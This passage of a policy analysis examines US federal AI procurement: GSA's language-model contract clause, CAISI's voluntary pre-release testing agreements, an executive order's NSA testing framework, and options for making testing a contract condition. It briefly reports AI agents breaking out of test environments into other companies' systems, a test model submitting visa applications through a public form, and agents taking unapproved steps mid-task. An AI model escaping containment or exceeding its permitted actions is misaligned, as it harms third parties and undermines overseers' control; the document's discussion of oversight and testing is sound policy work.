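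The government also wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos, almost immediately. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it", White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. Around then, the National Security Agency and NASA were reported to be starting to use it. A developer with a model this useful has good reason to doubt that refusing to let CAISI test its next one would keep the government away for long.

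The episode may also have made federal business less attractive to other developers. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process". A company deciding whether to accept testing in return for government sales now has to consider that an unrelated dispute could end those sales in an afternoon, which weakens its incentive to agree.

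## The GSA clause for language models in force since October 2026

Since 19 October 2026, GSA has had a standard clause for contracts in which the government buys a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The clause, numbered 552.239-7001 in GSA's acquisition regulation, is mainly meant to protect government data. For example, a contractor may not train its models on an agency's prompts unless the contract allows it. The clause also gives the government a right to test the model it is buying.

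When GSA wrote the clause, it had to decide which purchases to cover and how far the duties should extend beyond the company that signs. The drafters of a testing condition would face the same decisions. The clause does not cover the Defense Department's prototype awards because GSA's regulation does not govern them.

### Three versions in seven months

GSA planned to add AI terms to the Multiple Award Schedule in February 2026 through a refresh, a periodic update of the schedule's standing terms, according to GSA's *Significant Changes Attachment for MAS Refresh 31*. The draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March, a week after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and parts of it read like a response to that dispute. It would have let the government use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and said the system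 "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A company with Anthropic's rule against mass surveillance could hardly have accepted those terms.

The March draft also banned foreign AI systems, including any component developed by a non-U.S. company, and required contracting officers to use the clause in every contract "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". GSA (2026) took comments until 3 April, then held the clause back because of strong industry objections. The next refresh, in June, also omitted the clause, as Federal Schedules' *GSA MAS Refresh 32* (2026) noted.

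GSA published a second draft on 17 June and invited comments until 3 August. In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA had not yet decided whether to follow the draft with a formal rule or a deviation, which is an approved departure from its own regulation. It chose the deviation and issued the final text on 28 September, and contracting officers could use the clause at once. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause will stay in place until GSA withdraws it or, after another round of public comment, replaces it with a formal rule.

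The three versions differ most in what triggers them and whom they bind:

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies when | The government buys "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | An LLM will process government data | An LLM is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of it |
| Other companies | The contractor answers for anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Separate duties for four supply-chain roles | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
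| Foreign AI | Banned | Ban dropped, with screening by risk instead | Contractors must make the most of U.S. systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow "unbiased AI principles" | A detailed duty to ensure neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension of use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

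Supporters of a testing condition may find the procedure most encouraging. GSA had AI terms in force seven and a half months after publishing its first draft, without help from Congress and without finishing a formal rule. But a later GSA leadership could withdraw the terms just as easily.

### The two-part test

The final clause applies only if a purchase meets two conditions, according to a legal analysis by Mondaq (2026). The LLM must be a "material feature" of the system the government is buying, and government data must be "submitted directly to or produced by the LLM". Government data means what agency staff, or people acting for them, enter into the model and what it outputs. GSA removed logs from the definition, along with data merely "created for" the government.

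Chatbots, AI agents and document or productivity tools with an LLM can all meet the test, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The clause has two exclusions. It has no effect where a contractor uses an LLM only in its own internal systems, which the government neither buys nor has access to, or where the LLM is "incidental or ancillary" to a commercial product. Lawyers call such a clause self-deleting because it can appear in a contract without binding anyone. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a guide for contractors, says the contracting officer can override either exclusion and advises companies to check each order separately.

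The clause's test does not depend on how capable the model is. A small model that answers questions about parking permits meets it if the agency is buying a chatbot, while a frontier model that suggests file names in a records system probably does not. GSA was worried about data, and a weak model can leak an agency's files as easily as a strong one. A testing condition aimed at CAISI's subjects, such as knowledge of pathogens, would need a different trigger, because a parking chatbot does not need that testing.

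### Three purchases

Suppose the fisheries bureau from the earlier example, which used Claude in three teams, makes three new purchases.

The agency first buys 500 ChatGPT accounts from a reseller. The clause applies to this purchase because the language model is the whole product, staff type government data into it, and neither exclusion fits.

Next the bureau renews its office suite, which now includes an AI assistant, and here it is harder to tell whether the clause applies. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June draft left out ordinary products such as word processors and map tools. The final text expressly covers productivity tools with an LLM, but excludes products in which the LLM is incidental. If the bureau pays extra for the assistant or lists it among its requirements, the assistant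 is surely a material feature. If the bureau wants email and the assistant happens to come with it, the seller has a fair argument that the clause doesn't apply. The bureau could settle this by having its contracting officer specify that it does.

The seller of the office suite might also add the assistant in an update six months after the bureau signs. If the contracting officer had reasonably treated the suite as ordinary software, the bureau's staff would then be feeding documents to an LLM under a contract without the clause.

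Finally, the bureau hires a consulting firm to write a report on cod stocks, and the firm's analysts use Claude to summarise the bureau's data. The clause does not apply, even though the model has processed government data, because the bureau is buying a report and the tool stays inside the firm. It would apply if the firm gave the bureau's staff a login to the tool as part of the job. Under the March draft, the firm would have had 30 days after winning the contract to disclose every AI system it used to do the work. GSA dropped that requirement for internal tools in the final text, so the government may not learn which models its consultants use. Other rules on handling government information still apply to the firm.

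### New contracts, old contracts and OneGov

According to MeriTalk, the clause goes into new GSA solicitations (invitations to bid) issued from 19 October and the resulting contracts. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, though a seller of commercial software would normally have to agree.

GSA changes the schedule's terms through refreshes, which apply to new suppliers, and mass modifications, which propose the same changes to all existing ones. GSA planned to include the clause in Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November. A company that rejected a mass modification would risk its place on the schedule, so most will probably accept. This lets GSA extend a new condition to thousands of suppliers without negotiating with each of them.

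Whether the clause binds the OneGov agreements depends mainly on how each sale is made. The agreements are negotiated discounts that don't begin with a solicitation, so the rule for new solicitations does not clearly fit them. But most agencies order OneGov products under a schedule contract, often a reseller's, and new orders should carry the clause once the reseller accepts the contract modification. For example, agencies order Gemini for Government through Carahsoft. A bureau that ordered it in September 2026 would normally keep the old terms for the rest of its year, while one that ordered after Carahsoft accepted the modification would get the new terms at the same price of 47 cents.

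GSA included its own AI terms in OpenAI's agreement, but announced the deal on 10 September, more than two weeks before it issued the final clause. OpenAI must therefore have accepted an earlier version or separately negotiated wording, unless GSA showed it the final text in advance. Anthropic's agreement came eight days after the clause took effect, and agencies that order Claude through the schedule should get the clause in the same way as agencies that buy Gemini.

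The clause is less certain to reach sales outside the schedule. A Senate committee that buys Claude under its own contract would get the clause only if it wrote it in, and so would an agency that used the $1 offers to negotiate a separate contract outside GSA, as some did. But the March draft defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through GSA, which includes states and cities that buy technology from the schedule. A testing condition that used that definition could cover Utah's purchases as well as the fisheries bureau's.

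### Which suppliers have to comply

The June draft sorted companies by role, as LLM developers, operators, integrators or service providers, and passed duties to each through its own companion clause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In the final version, GSA replaced this with a rule based on what a company does with the data.

A contractor must pass the duties to any subcontractor that handles government data and designs, develops, deploys, or operates and monitors the AI. The categories of AI work come from NIST's guide to managing AI risk. GSA defined "subcontractor" broadly enough to include an ordinary supplier, so having only a standard sales agreement with the reseller doesn't exempt a developer.

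For the 500 ChatGPT accounts, this wording works better than those that failed in earlier examples. The reseller signs the contract, but the duties pass to OpenAI because it runs the model and receives the bureau's prompts. If the bureau bought Perplexity's service and chose Claude, Perplexity would sign, but the duties would pass to Anthropic because it would receive the prompts.

When the bureau uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Amazon runs the model on its own machines. If the bureau's prompts never reach Anthropic, the clause gives Amazon no reason to pass any duties on, so Anthropic has none under the contract even though it trained the model. This makes sense for data protection, since a company can't leak data it never receives. It would leave a serious gap in a testing condition, though, because only Anthropic could give CAISI a new Claude model before release. Nvidia's Bruce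 Andrews told GSA in the summer that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," but a duty to submit unreleased models has to fall on the developer.

The contractor must make its "best efforts" to check that its subcontractors comply, and can use their written assurances and existing security certificates to show that it has. It must report a material violation within 72 hours of learning of it. But a reseller learns about a change to ChatGPT only when OpenAI tells it, so Legal 500 advises contractors to rewrite their supply agreements to require this information. A large cloud company can probably insist on that, but a reseller like the hypothetical Brackwater Supply, with one $400,000 order, may have to accept whatever notice the developer gives all its customers.

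Mondaq notes that the final text still mentions the four roles from June, although GSA deleted their definitions and the companion clauses. A contractor could reasonably wonder whether GSA plans to restore them.

### Open models

GSA distinguishes three kinds of open AI. A fully open model is one whose developer has published its design, weights, code and training data. An open-weight model has public weights, but its training code and data are not public. An open component is a piece of open-source software within a larger system. Contractors don't have to pass on the clause's requirements about foreign ownership and control for fully open models or open components, but open-weight models are not exempt.

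Meta's Llama appears to be an open-weight model under these definitions, since Meta publishes the weights without the training data. The missing exemption probably matters little to Meta. If a contractor downloads Llama and runs it on its own servers, Meta never handles government data, so Meta isn't a subcontractor under the clause and the contractor alone is responsible for the model.

That may be tolerable for data security, because the contractor controls the servers, but the contractor can't give testers the next Llama before Meta publishes it. White House officials said in August that the government would review only closed models for security risks for now, according to a New York Times report cited in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The GSA clause and the White House policy both leave early testing of open-weight models to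 their developers.

### The government's right to test

Under the final clause, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM", covering "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The government may suspend use of the model "at any time". The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems.

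An automated assessment is a program that sends the model a set of questions and scores the answers. The March draft described tests of the system "as deployed and configured for government users", on the government's own benchmarks. The contractor had to supply the tools to run them, and the government did not have to reveal the questions. If the fisheries bureau asked its chatbot the same thousand factual questions every week, and the share of correct answers fell from 94% to 86% after an update, the bureau could suspend the chatbot the same day.

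This right is useful to a customer, but it differs from access before release. The bureau can test a model only once it has the product, and by then the public may have been using the same model for months. The right also covers only the model in the contract, not a stronger one that the developer keeps back.

The kind of access also matters. CAISI's testing for hacking and weapons capabilities is most informative when testers can use a version of the model with reduced safeguards, because they want to know what the model could do for someone who got past them. The words "other factors determined by the Government" seem broad enough to allow a chemical weapons benchmark, but an agency that ran one on its own chatbot would mostly collect refusals. It would learn that the filters work against plain questions, but very little about what the model could do without them.

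Under the GSA clause, an agency that dislikes the results can stop using the model, whereas under Carson's proposal a developer would need approval to win the contract. The GSA clause is in one respect harsher than a simple access condition, because the government can suspend the model without setting a pass mark. Under metered pricing, a supplier whose chatbot is suspended loses revenue from that agency but can still sell the same model to everyone else.

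### Notice when the model changes

The clause also covers models that change after the sale. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a planned "material change", such as adding or replacing an LLM. If the model's developer decides to retire it, the contractor must give notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the successor.

Under a separate notice requirement, the contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government of a "material change that materially increases" the bias of the model's output. The same deadline applies if a change weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. In the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, so the notice could come well after staff had started using the altered model. The notice reports a problem that already exists, and the developer or contractor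 judges whether the change was bad enough to report.

The 30-day notice is closer to what a testing condition would need. If a developer planned to launch a new model on 1 March and supply it to agencies that day, as Anthropic's promise of "continuous updates" suggested, the contractor would have to tell the contracting officer by 30 January. The government would learn of the model a month before the public launch but would have no right to examine it. A developer that preferred to keep its plans private could launch on 1 March, give notice the same day and supply agencies on 31 March. The public would then have the model throughout the notice period.

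The June 2026 executive order also sets a 30-day limit on voluntary early access. A drafter could combine the two by adding access for CAISI to the notice that contractors must already give, and starting the 30-day period before the first release to anyone.

GSA came close to proposing a right of this kind in March. Its first draft asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to give the government at least 30 days with both the old and new models before a major version change, and at least 15 days before a minor one. The agency could have used that time to compare the two on its own work. The draft would have delayed only the government's switch, and the developer could still have released the new model publicly at any time.

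### Objections and what GSA changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft by the August deadline. Several large companies made the same complaint about how it assigned responsibility. Palantir, which offers customers other companies' models through its platform, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform provider to the clause's standards for models it does not control. It also argued that GSA had no authority to make a governmentwide rule of this kind, and asked the agency to withdraw it.

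Nvidia argued that the clause would shut open models out of federal contracts if contractors had to pass duties to publishers that could not accept them. The publisher of an open model may have no relationship with the government and may never see its data. Microsoft had similar concerns about third-party and open models. PSC (2026), the Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, also called the June version's duties on open-weight developers unworkable. ACT (2026), a technology trade association, wanted GSA to exempt open developers that don't host services.

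GSA addressed most of the objection about open models by tying the duties to government data. It conceded much less to Palantir. The contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause even where another company controls the model, though it now only has to make "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors. GSA also limited what a contractor might owe for removing an AI system after a termination for cause to 25% of the affected order.

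The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, objected that contractors could not force a model's developer to disclose as much about the model's intermediate steps as GSA wanted. In the final version, a system that reasons or acts in several steps must provide a summary of the steps it records. MeriTalk notes that this doesn't mean explaining the model's internal reasoning.

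Civil-liberties groups were mostly worried about politics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn wrote jointly to GSA about the "unbiased AI principles" from a 2025 executive order. In the March draft, these principles required models to be neutral and free of "ideological dogmas". GSA replaced most of these requirements with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that Jessica Tillipman, whose warning about voluntary testing appeared earlier, greeted the change with "Hallelujah".

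The groups still have concerns about the remaining terms. Contractors must hand over documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, and the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the EFF said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant, and worried that officials could use it to refuse to work with a company whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the shorter version left less room for political misuse but that an official might still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

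McSherry's objection matters for testing conditions generally. A right to test for any factor the government chooses and to suspend at any time gives officials a lot of discretion. A developer might accept CAISI's tests of whether its model helps with cyberattacks but refuse a clause that let the same officials mark the model down for its opinions. Supporters of a testing condition would do well to list the subjects of the tests and exclude ideology.

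Companies warned GSA that they might sell to the government through other agencies' contracts instead. After the clause's final text came out, Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation said several parts could still keep technology companies out of the public sector. A testing condition found only in GSA contracts would give suppliers another reason to use other agencies' contracts.

### The GSA–CAISI memorandum and USAi

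In March 2026, the same month as the first draft of the clause, GSA and CAISI agreed on a memorandum on evaluating models in USAi, GSA's platform for trying them out. The clause's right to assess models is of little use to an agency with nobody who knows how to do it, and the fisheries bureau, for example, is unlikely to hire a testing team for its 500 accounts. The memorandum addresses this weakness by combining CAISI's testers with GSA's models and customers.

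The memorandum covers the models GSA offers on USAi. When the platform launched in August 2025, these came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but GSA can add or remove models as it likes. Claude was off the platform throughout March, so an arrangement limited to USAi would not have covered Anthropic just before it announced Mythos.

USAi does have one advantage for testing open-weight models such as Llama, which agencies can use there even though Meta has no current OneGov listing. CAISI could evaluate Llama as part of the platform without a contract between the government and Meta, but only after Meta releases the model.

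An agreement between two government offices places no duty on the developers. Any testing of unreleased models depends on CAISI's separate voluntary agreements with the companies.

The clause could make the results matter more. If CAISI found that an update had made the safeguards of a model on USAi much easier to bypass with prompts, every agency using that model under the new clause would have the right to suspend it. To use that right, an agency would have to hear about the finding and be willing to switch off a tool its staff use every day.

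## Government testing that developers accept without a contract

All four developers that won Defense Department awards in summer 2025 now voluntarily let CAISI test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in August 2024, when CAISI was still the U.S. AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that develops Gemini. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

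| Developer | Agreement with CAISI announced | Defense Department business |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024 | 2025 award; classified networks |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | 2025 award; excluded since March 2026 |
| Google | May 2026 | 2025 award; classified networks |
| xAI | May 2026 | 2025 award; classified networks |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Classified networks |

NIST does not appear to have announced any more agreements by late November. Meta is notably missing, as are Nvidia and Reflection, which agreed in May to supply the department's classified networks.

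The agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* let CAISI evaluate the developers' models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the companies. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which agencies don't get under the GSA clause. Testers from other parts of the government can take part, and some work can happen on classified systems.

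The announcement specifies no end date, notice period or penalty for leaving. NIST calls the agreements voluntary, so a developer can presumably withdraw or stop sending models and lose only CAISI's help.

It is also hard to tell which models CAISI has tested. In late 2024 the office and its British counterpart published results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models, but NIST named none of them. The total also seems to include tests done after release, so CAISI may have tested considerably fewer models before release.

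### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up another voluntary route, which runs mainly through the NSA. The text, in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could take three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, by measuring the model's hacking ability against a classified threshold.
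2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids.

A developer doesn't have to do any of this, but one that does would give the government access well before the public. If it planned to release a model to partners on 1 April and to everyone else in June, the government's access could start on 2 March. Anthropic staged its release of Mythos in a similar way in April, offering it first to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences.

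A period of "up to 30 days" could be as short as three days. The 30-day limit was a compromise, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Companies probably would not have argued over a period they don't have to grant unless they expected to take part or thought refusing would be awkward.

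The order covers only hacking, so a model with ordinary hacking skills but dangerous knowledge of pathogens would not become a "covered frontier model". CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical weapons, so its own agreements remain the main route for testing models for those risks.

The order doesn't make testing a condition of federal contracts, but it doesn't clearly prevent this either. Its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. An ordinary contract condition is hard to describe as licensing, because a company that refused it could still release its model and sell it to everyone except the government. The order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, including the power to decide what to buy. Carson's proposed "greenlight for release" would be easier to attack as preclearance, because officials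 would have to approve the release itself.

### The framework nobody outside can read

Unlike the order, the framework that carries it out is unpublished. It was due on 1 August. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was finished and that companies would meet officials the next day to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents.

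Officials classified the benchmarks and the threshold, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. They left the framework itself unclassified but did not publish it either. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, according to the Croatian news site tportal in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The official said the administration was also working with many other companies but did not name them. The framework was still unpublished more than a month later, CBS News reported on 10 September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

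*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure how well a model can attack computer systems, and that the government invites laboratories to take part but doesn't require them to. Outsiders can't see the rules meant to protect developers' secrets during testing, or which companies have agreed to take part.

| | CAISI's agreements | Framework under the order |
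|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
| Access begins before | Public release | Release to trusted partners |
| Longest access | Not announced | 30 days |
| Who decides which models count | Apparently the developer and CAISI | The NSA's director |
| What is public | An announcement | The order |

It isn't clear how closely the two routes are connected. The order doesn't mention CAISI, though it requires officials to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The May draft had left the department out, according to BGR. By October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described CAISI as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. CAISI may therefore do some of the testing for both routes, and a developer might satisfy both by handing over its model once.

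The secrecy would complicate turning the framework into a contract term. If GSA required every supplier of a "covered frontier model" to take part, OpenAI could probably read the document before agreeing, because it commented on the draft. But a reseller like the hypothetical Brackwater Supply would be promising to follow rules it had never read, and it wouldn't know whether its model was covered unless the developer told it.

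A developer would also struggle to challenge a decision it disagreed with, a concern Tillipman raised about using the order in purchasing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. The group wants research centres that work for the government, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI companies. But many depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better protected from pressure by developers than from pressure by the agency they were checking.

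### What a contract condition would add

The Defense Department made four awards in the summer of 2025, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with CAISI at the time, so a testing condition in the awards would have extended testing to Google and xAI. Those two signed agreements about ten months later. If they had accepted the condition, CAISI could have tested any models they released in between. Adding the condition to those awards today would reach no new developers, so the department would have to use its classified-network agreements, which include Nvidia and Reflection.

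For the four developers, then, a contract condition would mainly change their obligations, most simply by making voluntary testing mandatory. Developers "frequently" send CAISI versions of their models with fewer safeguards, and a contract could require them to do so every time, for a minimum number of days. It would also give the government a remedy if they refused.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States criticises the White House accord of 29 September 2026. In the accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia said what each company "should" do about safety, whereas a government lawyer would have insisted on "will" or "shall". When the committee makes an agreement with a company, the law requires the terms to be effective, verifiable,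 monitorable and enforceable.

By the standards of that list, CAISI's agreements do better than the accord because government testers get the models. The accord calls for outside evaluators, but it names no federal agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalties, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, so it could become more than a pledge. CAISI's agreements work while a developer cooperates, but outsiders can't verify them and NIST has announced no means of enforcing them.

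Calling something mandatory doesn't solve this. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The statement contained no penalties for noncompliance, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, which relayed a report by Axios. Under a contract condition, a developer that didn't comply would at least lose a sale, however small.

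Contracts offer less continuity in testing than they appear to. A developer could leave a voluntary agreement the week after an embarrassing result, while a testing term in OpenAI's current GSA agreement would bind the company until the end of 2028. But as Anthropic's removal showed, a contract can end over an unrelated dispute, and its testing term would end with it. The voluntary agreements have so far been more durable than Anthropic's contracts. They survived a change of president in 2025, and in May NIST still presented its earlier partnerships, including Anthropic's, as the foundation for the new ones.

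The strongest argument for a contract is probably that voluntary testing may not cover every model. NIST's announcement doesn't commit developers to submit them all. A company that releases six models in a year could send CAISI four in advance and leave out the two it is most worried about. Nobody outside would notice, because there is no public list of what CAISI tested. A contract could require the developer to report each frontier model it released and when CAISI first had access to it. This would take little effort and would reveal the gaps even if CAISI never ran another test.

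The contract would have to cover the signer's affiliates, though. Google Public Sector signed the defence award, so a clause covering only the signer's own models could give CAISI less access than Google DeepMind already provides voluntarily.

### Whether compulsion would cost cooperation

A developer that wants CAISI's findings has good reason to help its testers, because it can learn about a weakness before criminals find it, and the testers may know things about foreign hackers that the company doesn't. If a tester can't get the model to run properly, an engineer who wants the results will help quickly. If a contract requires the test, the company may send only what the clause lists and have its lawyers answer the questions. NIST presents the agreements as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements" and says it drafted them to be flexible. That flexibility is hard to reproduce in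 a contract clause, which has to be precise enough to enforce.

The risk is greater if a developer could lose its sales over a bad result, because it would then have a reason to submit its most cautious version and dispute every finding. CAISI might end up understanding the models less well, even with a legal right to test them.

Nobody has required these developers to accept testing, so the evidence is indirect. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it finds the testing useful. But Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, while the White House was considering some form of review. They may have volunteered partly because testing might otherwise have been required.

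Voluntary promises have also been tried for years. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023, said in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) that officials knew even then that pledges would not be enough. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic, so he isn't an outsider, but events since then support his view. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments and into other companies' systems, and the developers mostly found out afterwards.

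How much a testing duty would reduce cooperation depends on what it requires. A contract could require only that the developer keep an agreement with CAISI in force and give CAISI access to each new frontier model before release. CAISI could still settle the details with the company's engineers, as it does now, and a poor result would not by itself end the contract. Most of the benefits of volunteering would probably survive a duty like that, but they would be much less likely to survive a greenlight requirement like Carson's.

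### CAISI's capacity and independence

A contract condition can give CAISI access to more models than it has the staff to test. The office receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It has lost staff and has no permanent director. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, evidently Chris Fall, whom NIST introduced in May, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now does both jobs.

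If CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations began with the first agreements in August 2024, it completed about two a month. Evaluations may also be taking longer because many models now act as agents that carry out many steps. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that checking only the final result can miss serious mistakes. An agent might book the right flight but do something along the way that no customer would have allowed, and a tester would have to read the whole record to find out.

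The effect of a backlog depends on the condition's wording. Suppose three developers finish new models in the same two weeks and CAISI can examine only one properly. If the contract requires access for 30 days, all three can release on schedule, and two models reach the public with little or no testing. If it requires a completed test, two developers must wait because the government is short of staff. They would reasonably object, as would agencies waiting for the new models. An access condition is fairer to developers, but it can become a formality. Covering many more suppliers would make the backlog worse unless Congress also gave CAISI more money.

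If the testing became a formality, the public would have trouble noticing, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In late November, the latest assessment on NIST's page for CAISI was of GLM-5.2, which CAISI examined after the Chinese company Z.ai had published the model's weights in June. That assessment may help an agency decide whether to use Chinese software, but it doesn't show how the American developers' agreements are working.

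CAISI's independence has become less certain too. In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited to help manage CAISI six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the arrangement was already operating informally.

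Critics quoted in that report fear that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the office more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and a contract condition would make political interference more harmful. A developer that suspects interference in a voluntary test can withdraw and release its model anyway. If its federal sales depended on a completed test, officials could punish the company by delaying the test.

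Anthropic has particular reason to worry about that after Judge Lin's retaliation ruling. Drafters could reduce the danger by letting a developer supply its model once the access period ends, even if CAISI has not finished testing. But that would give up the power to hold back a model that CAISI had good reason to test for longer.

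## Which developers and deployments each form of condition would reach

The GSA and Defense Department cases suggest four ways to write a testing condition. All four would require the developer to give CAISI access to a model for 30 days, the limit in Trump's June 2026 order. The developer could then go ahead whatever the testers found.

- Wording A, the product clause, would go into GSA's contracts for language models. The contractor must let CAISI test the product for 30 days before agency staff use it, and again whenever a new model replaces the old one.
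- Wording B, the flowdown duty, would put the same duty into Defense Department agreements too, including prototype awards. The contractor must also pass it to the company that developed the model, which would then owe CAISI the access itself.
- Wording C, the company-wide condition, would apply to every kind of federal award. A company could not receive one, directly or as a supplier under somebody else's, unless it and its affiliates gave CAISI 30 days with each of their frontier models before releasing it to anyone outside.
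- Wording D, the internal-use condition, is wording C with an earlier deadline. CAISI would get its 30 days before the company's own staff put a frontier model to use, even if the company never meant to release it.

GSA could write A by itself, much as it wrote its October clause, and could borrow that clause's two-part test.

B would place a duty on the model's developer, whether or not that developer handles government data. GSA proposed such a duty in June and later dropped it. Pullin and colleagues warned at the time that contractors would still carry the burden for providers they might have no direct contract with.

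Carson's May letter to Trump comes closest to C, though he wanted approval as well as access. The letter also points towards D. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the government might review, among other subjects, "high impact internal deployment", meaning a developer's use of a powerful model for its own work. C and D would need a rule that binds every agency, including those that give grants, which would probably take an act of Congress.

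### The developers

The next table applies the four wordings to ten developers as of late November 2026. "Yes" means the developer would have to open at least one of its own models to CAISI testing or give up federal business. "Product only" means CAISI could test what agencies buy, but the developer would have no obligation to CAISI.

| Developer | A: product clause | B: flowdown duty | C: company-wide | D: internal use |
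|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, in direct sales | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, in direct sales | Yes, through GSA | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Product only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Product only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| Amazon | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| Meta | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Mistral | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
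| Alibaba | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Wording A binds whoever signs the contract, and OpenAI and Anthropic now sign when agencies buy from them directly. GSA still sends buyers of Gemini and Grok to resellers. A reseller could comply by giving CAISI a few ordinary accounts, and it has no version of the model with reduced safeguards to hand over.

Anthropic's cell under B is narrower than the others because the Defense Department still excludes the company. B could also miss a large civilian purchase. According to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in October that it intended to award a contract for Claude without competition. If HHS signs that contract itself instead of ordering through GSA, neither A nor B would apply.

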